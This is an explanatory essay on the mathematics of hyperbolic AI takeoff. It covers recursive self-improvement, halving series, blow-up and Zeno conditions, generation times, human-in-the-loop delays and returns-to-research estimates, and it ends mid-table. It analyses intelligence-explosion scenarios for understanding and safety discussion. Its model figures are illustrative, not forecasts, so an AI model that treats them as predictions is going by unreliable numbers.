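# Hyperbolic AI takeoff from faster research, and what keeping humans in the loop changes

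## How is faster research supposed to lead to a singularity?

Hyperbolic takeoff is a hypothesis about what could happen once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI systems. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In a hyperbolic takeoff, the gaps between discoveries shrink so fast that infinitely many discoveries fit into a finite time. On a graph, the speed of research climbs towards a vertical line at a definite date. Whether real research could follow such a curve, even for a while, depends a good deal on which parts of the work would speed up and which would still take as long as they do now. Human decisions and checks are obvious candidates for the parts that would stay slow.

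An *insight* here is a discovery that multiplies the speed of AI research by some factor once researchers use it. In the simplest case, that factor is always the same. If it is two and the first insight takes 12 months, the second takes 6 months, the third takes 3, and the fourth takes 1.5, so they arrive at months 12, 18, 21 and 22.5. Each insight halves the time left until month 24, so even the thousandth arrives before then. As month 24 approaches, research speed, measured in insights per month, passes every finite level.

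A weak form of the loop already exists. AI companies use their systems to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out. The runaway version involves a later system that could handle the whole development cycle, from posing the research question to testing the new model. Both count as *recursive self-improvement*, at least in the broad sense used by the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which covers any case where AI systems contribute to better AI systems, whether humans do almost all of the work or none of it.

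### Where the halving series comes from

The idea of the feedback loop came before the arithmetic. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000, but in this passage he didn't say how long the later steps would take. His description fits a process with ten years between machines as well as one that finishes in an afternoon.

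Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supplied the dates. Solomonoff worked on the mechanisation of inductive inference, and he started from the observation that the cost of computing halved about every four years. Human computer scientists were responsible for that. If artificial computer scientists one day matched them in number, he reasoned, the field would be twice as large and costs would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial scientists, who would cut costs faster still. He wrote this as a pair of equations:

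$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, part human and part machine, with the human community counted as 1. *x* is the amount of computing power a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending on machines. The community grows by the amount of computing power the money buys, and computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set the constant *A* so that a community of size 1 reproduces the familiar halving of computing costs every four years.

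For any positive rate of spending, *c* goes to infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff put that date 4.62 years after the start if each year's budget could buy, at starting prices, the equivalent of the whole human community. With a tenth of that budget, it was 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, which gives some idea of how strongly the feedback drives growth. He thought the countdown might start about forty years after he wrote, or around now, and that a community a hundred times larger was very likely within the following 11 years.

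Many retellings are simpler than this. In Ord's, computing speed doubles after 2 years, then after 1 year, then after half a year, and so on, so the series ends at year 4. That series isn't in Solomonoff's essay, although it is a fair reduction of his idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his writing on the dangers of AI, had described it by 1996. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes it from an essay Yudkowsky wrote that year. In a mailing-list message, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Yudkowsky (1996) gave the argument in a few lines. Computer power doubles every two years. Once computers do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them, so it goes to infinity four years after those researchers reach human equivalence.

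The argument depends mostly on the word "subjective". Yudkowsky (2008) explained why in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Past chip progress fits a rule that speeds double every eighteen calendar months, but it fits equally well a rule that they double every eighteen months of researchers' thinking and building, because human brains have always run at the same speed. The two rules differ only when the researchers are software running on the chips they improve. The second rule then gives a doubling after 18 months, another after 9 more, and so on. Yudkowsky distinguished this from engineers merely using computers. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future might shorten the next doubling from eighteen months to seventeen.

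These scenarios all involve faster hardware. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion, and either could happen without the other. He also describes a scenario that combines them, in which each machine takes two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and this continues indefinitely. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence would grow without limit.

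In his *Superintelligence FAQ*, the essayist Scott Alexander imagines an AI that starts at forty breakthroughs a year and gets 10% faster with each one. The first takes about 9 days, and each later one takes 1/1.1 times as long as the one before. Such a series sums to eleven times its first term, so infinitely many breakthroughs would take about 100 days. An AI that started on January 1 would finish by the second week of April. (Alexander has it making a breakthrough every second by March 29, about twelve days earlier than a steady 10% gain allows.) Gaining 10% per breakthrough instead of doubling in speed lengthens the total from two times the first interval to eleven times, but the total is still finite.

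Alexander called this loop exponential, and in the same sentence described it as "blindingly fast as it approaches an asymptote". Those descriptions conflict, because an exponential curve has no vertical asymptote, however steep it gets.

### Three kinds of fast growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that becomes infinite at a finite date *t*\*. It has the form 1/(*t*\* − *t*), or a power of that. The opening example has this form, since when each insight comes into use, research speed relative to the start is 24/(24 − *t*), with *t* in months. This is 2 at month 12, 4 at month 18, and 8 at month 21.

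| Growth of research speed | Length of doublings 1 to 5 (months) | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 120 months | never finished |
| Super-exponential, no end date | 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 | about 35 months | never finished |
| Hyperbolic | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | just under 24 months | 24 months |

In the middle row, doubling times shrink towards zero, as they do in hyperbolic growth, but so slowly that their sum is infinite. Ord thinks that modellers have neglected this kind of growth. The next section explains what determines whether the sum is finite or infinite.

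These labels depend partly on the units. The logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. But taking the logarithm doesn't remove a finite end date. If a quantity becomes infinite in month 24, so does its logarithm. Research speed is also easier to measure than intelligence, because one can count insights per month without settling what intelligence is.

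### What "singularity" means here

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity": a loose one (rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences), a strict one (speed and intelligence go to infinity), and a middle one, which he adopts (Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything goes to infinity). Tim Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that people now use "Singularity" even for growth that contains no mathematical singularity. They credit Solomonoff with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth from AI self-improvement. Below, a *finite-time singularity* is a property of a model: some quantity in it passes every finite level before a certain date.

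Hardly anyone who uses such models expects the real quantity to become infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field does. Solomonoff remarked that such infinities usually mean the equations break down near the infinite point, and Yudkowsky and Chalmers both say that physics rules out a literal infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S well before the critical date, as usually happens with fast growth in finite systems.

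The modellers claim that a hyperbola could fit the early part of the curve better than an exponential would. Ord points out that a fit over a short time can still cover a huge range of capability. In the 12, 6, 3 series, the tenth insight brings research to 1,024 times its starting speed with less than a day left before month 24. If the model failed at that moment, it would still have correctly predicted a thousandfold acceleration.

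Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, holds a view like this and has put rough numbers on it. He expected the efficiency of AI to double about once a year with humans alone doing the research, and perhaps every six months by the time AI does most of the work. After that, he expected "a roughly hyperbolic trajectory over successive doublings". He expects this partly because economic growth has accelerated enormously over the long run, though he grants that people dispute whether the record supports a hyperbola or only a dramatic acceleration.

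Christiano uses "hyperbolic" for any curve of the form 1/(*t*\* − *t*)^α, where *t*\* is the date of the singularity. Calling growth "roughly hyperbolic" therefore leaves that date quite open, even for someone who accepts the starting figures, because it depends heavily on α. If the first doubling takes six months and α is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the singularity is a year away. If α is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and the singularity is about twenty months away.

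### What the series takes for granted

Nobody disputes the sums. The doubtful part is what goes into them.

For the 12, 6, 3 series to continue, every insight has to speed up research by the same factor. When the tenth insight arrives, research already runs at 512 times its original speed, and that insight has to double it again, an absolute gain 512 times as large as the first one's. This isn't absurd, because many improvements in computing are percentage improvements, which yield larger absolute gains when the starting level is higher. But if each insight added the same fixed amount of speed, growth would be exponential and would not reach a singularity.

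The argument also requires that insights not get harder to find. The series assumes that the tenth insight takes as much research work as the first, done in less time. In the 1996 exchange, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the task of getting smarter might become difficult so quickly that smarter beings take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that a hardware loop could outrun any task, however its difficulty grew. Hanson (1996) replied the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still needed an argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Hanson seems to have had the stronger case, because a fixed doubling time in subjective years already assumes that hardware doublings don't get harder, which is what he doubted.

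Finally, no step may take a fixed amount of calendar time. To meet this condition in 2008, Yudkowsky had to stipulate that the researchers ran on the chips, and the rest of humanity too, because the researchers need customers and investors. He also gave them robotic hands and sensors that speed up along with everything else. He called the result not the tiniest bit realistic and offered it only to illustrate what strong feedback does to a curve. If any one of those things stayed at its old speed, it could become the step that everything else waits for.

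The clearest example of a fixed delay is a *human in the loop*, which means that an improvement can't speed up further research until a person has done some necessary step, such as choosing what to try, checking a result or approving its use. Suppose that step takes one week per insight. From about the seventh insight onwards, the person would take longer than the machines, and the singularity would no longer arrive at a finite date.

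## When do repeated speedups add up to a finite time?

The halving series has a continuous counterpart, and the equation makes it easier to see how much each assumption matters. Let *s* be the *working speed* of the AI systems, meaning how fast they do their own part of the research relative to the start. At first they find *k* insights a year, and at working speed *s* they find *ks* a year. Each insight multiplies *s* by a factor *g*, which is the same as adding ln *g* to ln *s*. So ln *s* rises at a rate of *ks* ln *g* a year, which means that

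$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k\ln(g)\,s^2$$

Working speed appears squared because it matters twice. Faster systems find insights more often, and each insight then adds more speed in absolute terms. The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow 1/*s*, which falls at the constant rate *k* ln *g*. It starts at 1 and reaches zero after a finite time, and at that moment *s* is infinite:

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 - k\ln(g)\,t}, \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{k \ln g}$$

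If each insight doubles speed and the first would take a year at the starting speed (*g* = 2 and *k* = 1), the equation gives a *t*\* of 1.44 years, but the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2 years. The equation gives a shorter time because in it, partial insights also raise speed. Half an insight makes the systems 41% faster, whereas in the series they work at the old speed until the whole insight is in use. The first doubling therefore takes 0.72 years in the equation instead of 1, and every later doubling is shorter in the same proportion.

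The continuous equation approximates the series well when each insight is small, but poorly when each is large. The series adds up to *g*/(*k*(*g* − 1)), so if each insight adds 10% to speed, the series ends after 11 years and the continuous equation after 10.5. If each insight multiplies speed by ten, the series ends after 1.11 years and the continuous equation after 0.43.

The roboticist Moravec (1999) modeled the same loop in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumed that each unit added to the world's knowledge, *W*, multiplies computer speed, *V*, so that *V* = e^*W*. As long as humans add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Once computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their own speed, *V* grows at a rate proportional to *V*², as *s* does above.

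### If each insight is harder than the last

Now suppose each insight needs *c* times as much work as the one before, and the systems do that work *g* times as fast. Each insight then takes *c*/*g* times as long as the one before, and the total time is finite only if *c*/*g* is below 1. In the table, the first insight takes 12 months and each one doubles working speed, so the ratio is *c*/2.

| Work per insight grows by | Time for insights 1 to 5 (months) | First ten insights | All insights | Growth of working speed |
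|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 24 months | 24 months | hyperbolic |
| *c* = 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 | 45 months | 48 months | hyperbolic |
| *c* = 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | never finished | exponential |
| *c* = 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 | 113 years | never finished | roughly *t*^1.7 |

Ten insights make the systems about a thousand times faster in every row, but the wait for them ranges from two years to more than a century. The second row matters most for the debate, because research keeps getting 50% harder with every insight and the singularity still arrives, only two years later than it would if the difficulty stayed constant. A sceptic therefore has to show that ideas get harder to find at least as fast as they speed research up, not just that they get harder to find.

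The condition doesn't depend on the starting rate *k*. Starting with more chips would shorten every entry in a row but wouldn't move the process to another row.

Someone who expects diminishing returns might write the model differently. Let *Q* be all the research done so far, and let it accumulate at a rate equal to working speed, which is *Q*^*b*. If *b* is 1, growth is exponential. If *b* is below 1, growth is no faster than a power of time. For example, working speed rises in a straight line when *b* is ½. The value *b* = 1 is not necessarily the best case, even though twice the research then gives twice the speed, which sounds like no diminishing returns. If it were the best case, an intelligence explosion, which needs *b* above 1, would require a very unusual field of research.

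But this is the same model as the table in different units. If each insight takes *c* times as much work as the last, total work after *n* insights grows roughly as *c*^*n* while speed grows as 2^*n*, so *b* = ln 2/ln *c*. The supposed best case, *b* = 1, is the row *c* = 2, in which each insight takes twice as much work as the one before. If each takes only 1.5 times as much, *b* is about 1.7. The mathematics allows *b* to exceed 1, so its value has to be measured.

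Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same threshold by analogy with epidemics. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev defines a similar reproduction number for AI research:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives the development process, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. In the insight model with χ = 1, this number is again ln 2/ln *c*, which is about 1.7 for *c* = 1.5, 1 for *c* = 2 and 0.63 for *c* = 3. Including χ is useful because an AI system may produce many good ideas and still have little effect if its code fails evaluation or never reaches the next model.

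Burtsev also extends the idea to several organisations. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other. Neither would take off alone, but their combined number is 1.1. Estimates of *c* from a single company could therefore miss part of the feedback.

These models are not independent support for one another, because they all assume that difficulty rises as a fixed power of what research has already achieved. This convenient assumption also makes the boundary look simpler than it is.

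### Growth between exponential and hyperbolic

Ord drops the fixed power. He lets *A* stand for some measure of AI capability and allows its rate of growth to be any function of its current level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A)$$

Growth is super-exponential if *f*(*A*)/*A*, the percentage growth rate, eventually passes every fixed level. To find out whether there is also a singularity, one adds up the time that the climb takes. At level *A*, a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the whole climb takes

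$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this integral is finite, *A* passes every finite level before *t*\*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He adds that *f* must stay positive at every level, because *A* would never get past a level at which growth stops.

For powers of *A*, the integral is finite whenever the power is above 1, even slightly. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gives a neat form of this result. He writes the power as (*n* + 1)/*n* and starts *A* at 1, and the solution is

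$$A(t) = \left(\frac{n}{n-t}\right)^n$$

If a quantity *x* starts at 1 and grows at the rate d*x*/d*t* = *x*^(1 + 1/*n*), with *n* positive, it becomes infinite at time *t* = *n*. A power of 2 puts this singularity at time 1, a power of 1.1 at time 10, and a power of 1.01 at time 100. A power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, which stays finite at every finite time.

Within this family, then, all super-exponential growth is singular. Outside it, there are exceptions, of which Ord's main example is

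$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A$$

The percentage growth rate here is log *A*, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But log *A* itself grows at a rate equal to log *A*, so it is an ordinary exponential, and *A* is an exponential of an exponential. Each squaring of *A* takes the same amount of time. If *A* goes from 10 to 100 in a year, it reaches 10,000 after two years and 100 million after three. *A* never becomes infinite, because the blow-up integral is log log *A*, which grows without limit, though extremely slowly.

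Multiplying by a further factor of log log *A* gives even faster growth, a triple exponential. Adding more factors of this kind never produces a singularity, however many there are, but raising the last factor in any of these products to a power even slightly above 1 does.

According to Ord, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge that *A* log *A* was more plausible than a power above 1, because it avoids the vertical asymptote. Kurzweil thought that long-run data already showed double-exponential growth, and he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. That objection is weaker than it looks, because a finite world can't sustain double-exponential growth for ever either.

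A better reason to take *A* log *A* seriously is that the two factors could have different causes. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity is proportional to log *A* because they learn a little from one another's work, their combined productivity is proportional to *A* log *A*. Even so, Ord thinks this form alone would be little more than an interesting footnote. A slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find, or for researchers to duplicate one another's work, would push the process out of such a narrow range.

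### A feedback loop takes time to go around

Ord changes his view because improvements don't feed back instantly. Someone has to design, train and test the better system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time for one pass around the loop the *generation time*. He compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel the distance. Steps that short hardly matter, but the generation time in AI research can be months or years.

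If every pass takes the same time, there can be no singularity, however large the improvements are. Only finitely many passes fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the passes get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

Suppose that in the insight model, the systems still find insights in proportion to their working speed, and each insight still doubles that speed, but the gains only take effect when a new AI model comes out, every six months. With one insight a year at the start, working speed is 1.4 after the first release, 2.3 after the second, then 5.1, then 31, and about 1.2 million after two and a half years. Six months later it is a number with about 180,000 digits. Working speed is finite on every date, so this process has no singularity. Nobody should believe the last few figures, but they show that removing the singularity from a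 model needn't slow it down much, and that a fixed delay makes a process manageable only if the gain per pass is also limited.

Burtsev's model also has a fixed delay, but in it the rising difficulty of research does limit the gain. However much research effort a developer adds, a small lead in capability can grow at a rate of at most ln R/τ, where R is the reproduction number and τ is the delay. This means the lead can become at most R times as large with each pass around the loop. Faster growth requires a shorter development cycle. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so if R stayed constant above 1, the underlying quantity would grow as a double exponential, which fits Ord's view that such growth is normal when loops take time.

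For a singularity, then, the passes have to get shorter. Ord proves a theorem that says exactly how much shorter. Let *T*ₙ be the length of the *n*th pass and Δ*A*ₙ the capability it adds. A singularity occurs if and only if both of these hold:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

He calls the first one the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps in a finite time. The second, the boundlessness condition, requires capability to pass every finite level if the loop runs forever. The proof has three cases. If the lengths of the passes have an infinite sum, only finitely many passes happen before any given date, so capability is still finite then. If the gains have a finite sum, capability has a limit. If the lengths have a finite sum and the gains don't, infinitely many passes happen before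 some date and carry capability past every level.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the *n*th pass takes time 1/*n* and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*, so *A* grows extremely fast with each pass. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite, so there is no singularity. In the second, the *n*th pass takes time 1/*n*^1.01 and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. There is a singularity because the total time is finite and the total gain is infinite.

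A singular process can still be slow. In the second example, the singularity arrives after about 100.6 times the length of the first pass. Halfway there, the loop has run about 10^30 times and capability has risen by about 69. To an observer, growth so far would have looked roughly linear. The theorem classifies processes by where they would end up if they ran forever, but people concerned with safety usually care about the next few factors of a thousand.

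Moravec had found the boundary in the special case where each generation of computers designs the next, so that faster machines shorten the time per generation. If speed rises in proportion to the generation number, the times follow the earlier series of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on, which has no finite total. If it rises with the square of the generation number, they are 12, 3, 1.3, 0.75 months and so on, and add up to just under 20 months. Ord reports the exact threshold, which is that the *n*th generation must be more than *n* log *n* log log *n*… times as fast as the first, with the same chain of logarithms as before. Moore's law could therefore slow down a great deal and still allow a singularity, provided nothing else in the loop takes a fixed amount of time.

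### Generation time and doubling time

People who track AI progress usually report doubling times. These mix the length of the loop with the size of the improvement:

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\text{generation time}}{\text{number of doublings per pass}}$$

Ord points out that a loop doubling capability every second has the same doubling time as one quadrupling it every two seconds. This is often convenient, but it means doubling times can't be used to tell whether growth is singular.

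Suppose that each pass takes six months and adds *A*² to *A*. Starting from 2, *A* goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. During those four passes, the doubling time is 3.8 months, then 2.1, 1.1 and 0.55. It falls by about half each time, so a chart of doubling times looks like the one for the halving series. But every pass still takes six months, so there is no singularity. Doubling times that shrink towards zero are a sign of super-exponential growth, but a singularity also requires the passes to shorten fast enough that their total time is finite.

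Ord concludes from this that super-exponential growth without a singularity is the default. The argument seems sound, and it applies directly to the *c*/2 condition, which assumes that every insight immediately speeds up the search for the next one. If insights have to wait for a training run, a value of *c* below 2 still gives super-exponential growth, but not a singularity unless training runs shrink along with everything else. The Forethought report considered systems that keep shortening their own training, but didn't suggest that this could go on indefinitely.

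### Where the curve would bend

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI research contains many loops at once. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, improving the main training process takes months, and rewriting a *scaffold* (the software that gives a model tools and instructions) can take seconds. The fastest loops are also the narrowest, so a fixed model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold might make some progress but would probably soon run out of useful changes.

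What a minimum generation time does to the curve depends on the gain per pass. If each pass adds a fixed amount, growth settles into a straight line. If each pass multiplies capability by a fixed factor, which Ord finds quite plausible, growth settles into an exponential that is much steeper than the one it started from. He describes such an explosion in phases:

- Phase 0 is ordinary exponential progress, at the pace of human research.
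- In phase 1, AI systems take over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speeds. The growth rate itself rises, so this phase is super-exponential.
- Phase 2 begins once the generation time can fall no further. Growth is exponential again, at the new and faster rate.
- In phase 3, capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

If no pass in the 12, 6, 3 series can take less than a month, the passes last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each. Working speed exceeds a thousand times its starting level after 28.5 months instead of 24. It then keeps doubling every month, or growing about 4,000-fold a year, until it nears a ceiling. A hyperbola would fit the first two years quite well but would not fit the later growth at all.

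Even growth with no super-exponential phase could be dangerous. Ord's example is AI that makes research ten times as fast, so that each year brings a decade of progress. The shape of the curve doesn't change, but companies and governments get a tenth of the time to react to each step.

The ceiling in phase 3 may be far below the limits of intelligence. The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm, and the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Training data may lack what a system would need for certain skills. An explosion could also stall earlier because of some limitation in the system that began it, so two explosions with different starting points might well stop at different levels. Ord sees these limits as a reason not to describe the result of an explosion as necessarily omniscient or perfectly rational.

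The simple models can't produce a ceiling on their own. Even in the row *c* = 3 of the table, working speed rises without limit, although very slowly. One has to put the ceiling in by hand, and Burtsev does. In his main scenarios research gets harder without limit as capability nears a fixed frontier, which always brings the reproduction number back below 1. He sets the model up so that, without feedback, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly broad human-level competence) arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. Then he varies the strength of the feedback:

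- Weak feedback never brings the reproduction number above 1, but superintelligence still comes 22 years earlier.
- With feedback just strong enough to cross the threshold for a while, the gap between AGI and superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to 12.
- The strongest feedback he tries reduces the gap to less than six months.

Burtsev chose values that would show different kinds of behaviour, so these dates aren't forecasts. He says no direct evidence yet establishes how strong the feedback is or how fast research gets harder. The comparison still shows that a loop can bring superintelligence forward by decades while staying below the threshold for self-amplification.

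### What is supposed to become infinite?

So far *A* has stood for "capability", but the shape of its growth depends on how we measure it. Chess programs, for example, often improve linearly in Elo points, which are logarithmic, and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

The end date is still finite after that change of scale, and Ord generalises the point. He calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If one of them has a singularity, the other has it at the same time, though they can grow at very different rates before then. In the opening example, research speed follows a hyperbola towards month 24, but the number of insights is only the logarithm of that speed. There are four insights by month 23 and infinitely many more in the last month.

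A change of measure can create a singularity when one measure is bounded and the other isn't. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of tasks and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. After ten months it makes no mistakes. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. That number follows a hyperbola with a singularity at ten months, even though the system has only reached 100% on one kind of task. Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a term from physics for a singularity that a different choice of measure removes.

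Ord applies the point to a widely quoted measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. This "time horizon" is somewhat like a time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, however long, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality. Ord doubts that a rising time horizon would shorten generation times much, because it measures duration, not speed. Computing efficiency has a related weakness, because even unlimited computing power might not help a system much in fields where nobody has a clean way to score its output.

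Working speed is a better measure here than most because it feeds back into further speedups. But it measures how quickly a system does research, not what the system could do in other areas.

### Can measurements settle the matter?

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, believe that they can. Their mathematical test is essentially the blow-up condition. If capability *I* always grows at least as fast as *aI*^*p*, with *p* above 1, it becomes infinite by

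$$T \le \frac{I(0)^{1-p}}{a(p-1)}$$

With *p* = 2 and a starting value of 1, this is the date derived at the beginning, 1/(*k* ln *g*). If *p* is at most 1 and the factor *a* stays bounded, there is no singularity. The paper then adds limits on electrical power, cooling and bandwidth, which cap how much information a data centre can process. This cap rules out a singularity only if the capability gained from each bit of processing doesn't rise too steeply with capability. A power limit alone would not stop a loop in which better software gets more and more out of the same electricity.

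Jafari and colleagues propose estimating *p* from recent data. If the data don't show that *p* is above 1, and observed progress stays within the physical limits, they would certify that no singularity lies ahead. That conclusion goes well beyond what such data could support, because a short or noisy series will usually fail to show that *p* is above 1 even when it is.

The estimate also depends on where the capability scale has its zero, which they set at a reference date. With that zero, the hyperbola at the start of this section has an apparent *p* below 1 until working speed has doubled, so the test would miss a singularity during the period when a warning would be most useful. Their scale also compares a system's errors with the lowest errors possible. If those minimum values are right, the scale has a maximum, and capability could never become infinite on it.

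A better measure wouldn't remove the basic difficulty, which Ord acknowledges. Whether a singularity exists depends on *f*(*A*) at every level up to infinity and on the length of every future pass, but data cover only a finite range. Slow growth in one range can be followed by faster growth later, or the reverse. Suppose that monthly growth rates go from 10% to 20% to 30%. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, *A* grows as e^(0.05*t*²), which is super-exponential but has no singularity. Someone who considered only the power-law models would conclude from the same three rates that growth was hyperbolic.

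It is just as easy to mistake hyperbolic growth for exponential growth. Moravec's formula with a power of 1.01 has a singularity at time 100, while a true exponential never has one. At time 10, *A* is about 38,000 under the formula and would be about 22,000 under the exponential. Both have grown more than ten-thousandfold by then but differ by a factor of less than two, and a small error in the measured growth rate would hide that difference.

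Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for a singularity and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would add evidence on whether the exponent is changing, and on how far and how quickly generation times could fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Jafari and colleagues leave delays of this kind to future work, so their test does not include generation times, which decide the question on Ord's account.

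Likewise, an estimate of *c* well below 2 would be good evidence that the next few doublings will come faster than the last few, as long as the development cycle can shrink too. We could infer very little from it about the hundredth doubling.

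## Do insights get harder faster than they speed research up?

Nobody counts insights, so we can't directly measure *c*, the factor by which each insight raises the work needed for the next. But economists have spent decades measuring something very close to it in other fields. Most recent work on AI takeoff uses their model, and the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

### The economists' model of new ideas

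Charles Jones published the model in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology. For AI, it usually means software efficiency, so when *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI systems. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many people working at the same time get only about 52% more done.

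The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ*L*^λ*A*^(−β). If β is 0.5, a team of fixed size improves the software half as fast, in percentage terms, once the software is four times as good.

With a fixed number of researchers, then, growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed steady technological growth to a continuing rise in the number of researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that his explanation fits industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken more and more research effort.

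AI could change this because better software supplies more researchers. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips *C*, then *L* = *C* · *A*, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Each time the software, *A*, doubles, the next doubling needs *c* = 2^β times as much work, but the enlarged research force does that work 2^λ times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is greater than β, this factor is less than 1 and growth is hyperbolic. This is the *c*/2 condition with 2^λ in place of 2, to allow for duplicated work.

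Most estimates are of the ratio *r* = λ/β, called the *returns to research*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If no work is duplicated, *r* equals 1/log₂(*c*), which is the exponent *b* from the previous section.

Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of the ratio. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values generally differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1. From here on, *r* means the ratio.

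Ord also points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with systems becoming more numerous but no smarter. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter, and presumably would whenever that was more productive.

### What the history of software suggests

One can estimate *r* without knowing λ or β separately. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady percentage rates, *r* is the first rate divided by the second. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, *r* is 2. Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* calls this the conventional way to tell whether the feedback loop would explode.

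The most widely used estimates of *r* come from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and the research paper behind it. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) reports these estimates as about 1.4 for the efficiency of training image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For the efficiency of running finished programs, they are 0.8 in computer chess, 1.1 in linear programming (a common kind of optimisation) and 3.5 for problem solvers. The estimates therefore fall on both sides of 1, and none comes from research on language models.

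*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the ImageNet figure and adjusts it for a company whose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (ImageNet estimate) | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds bring further gains | 4 |
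| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
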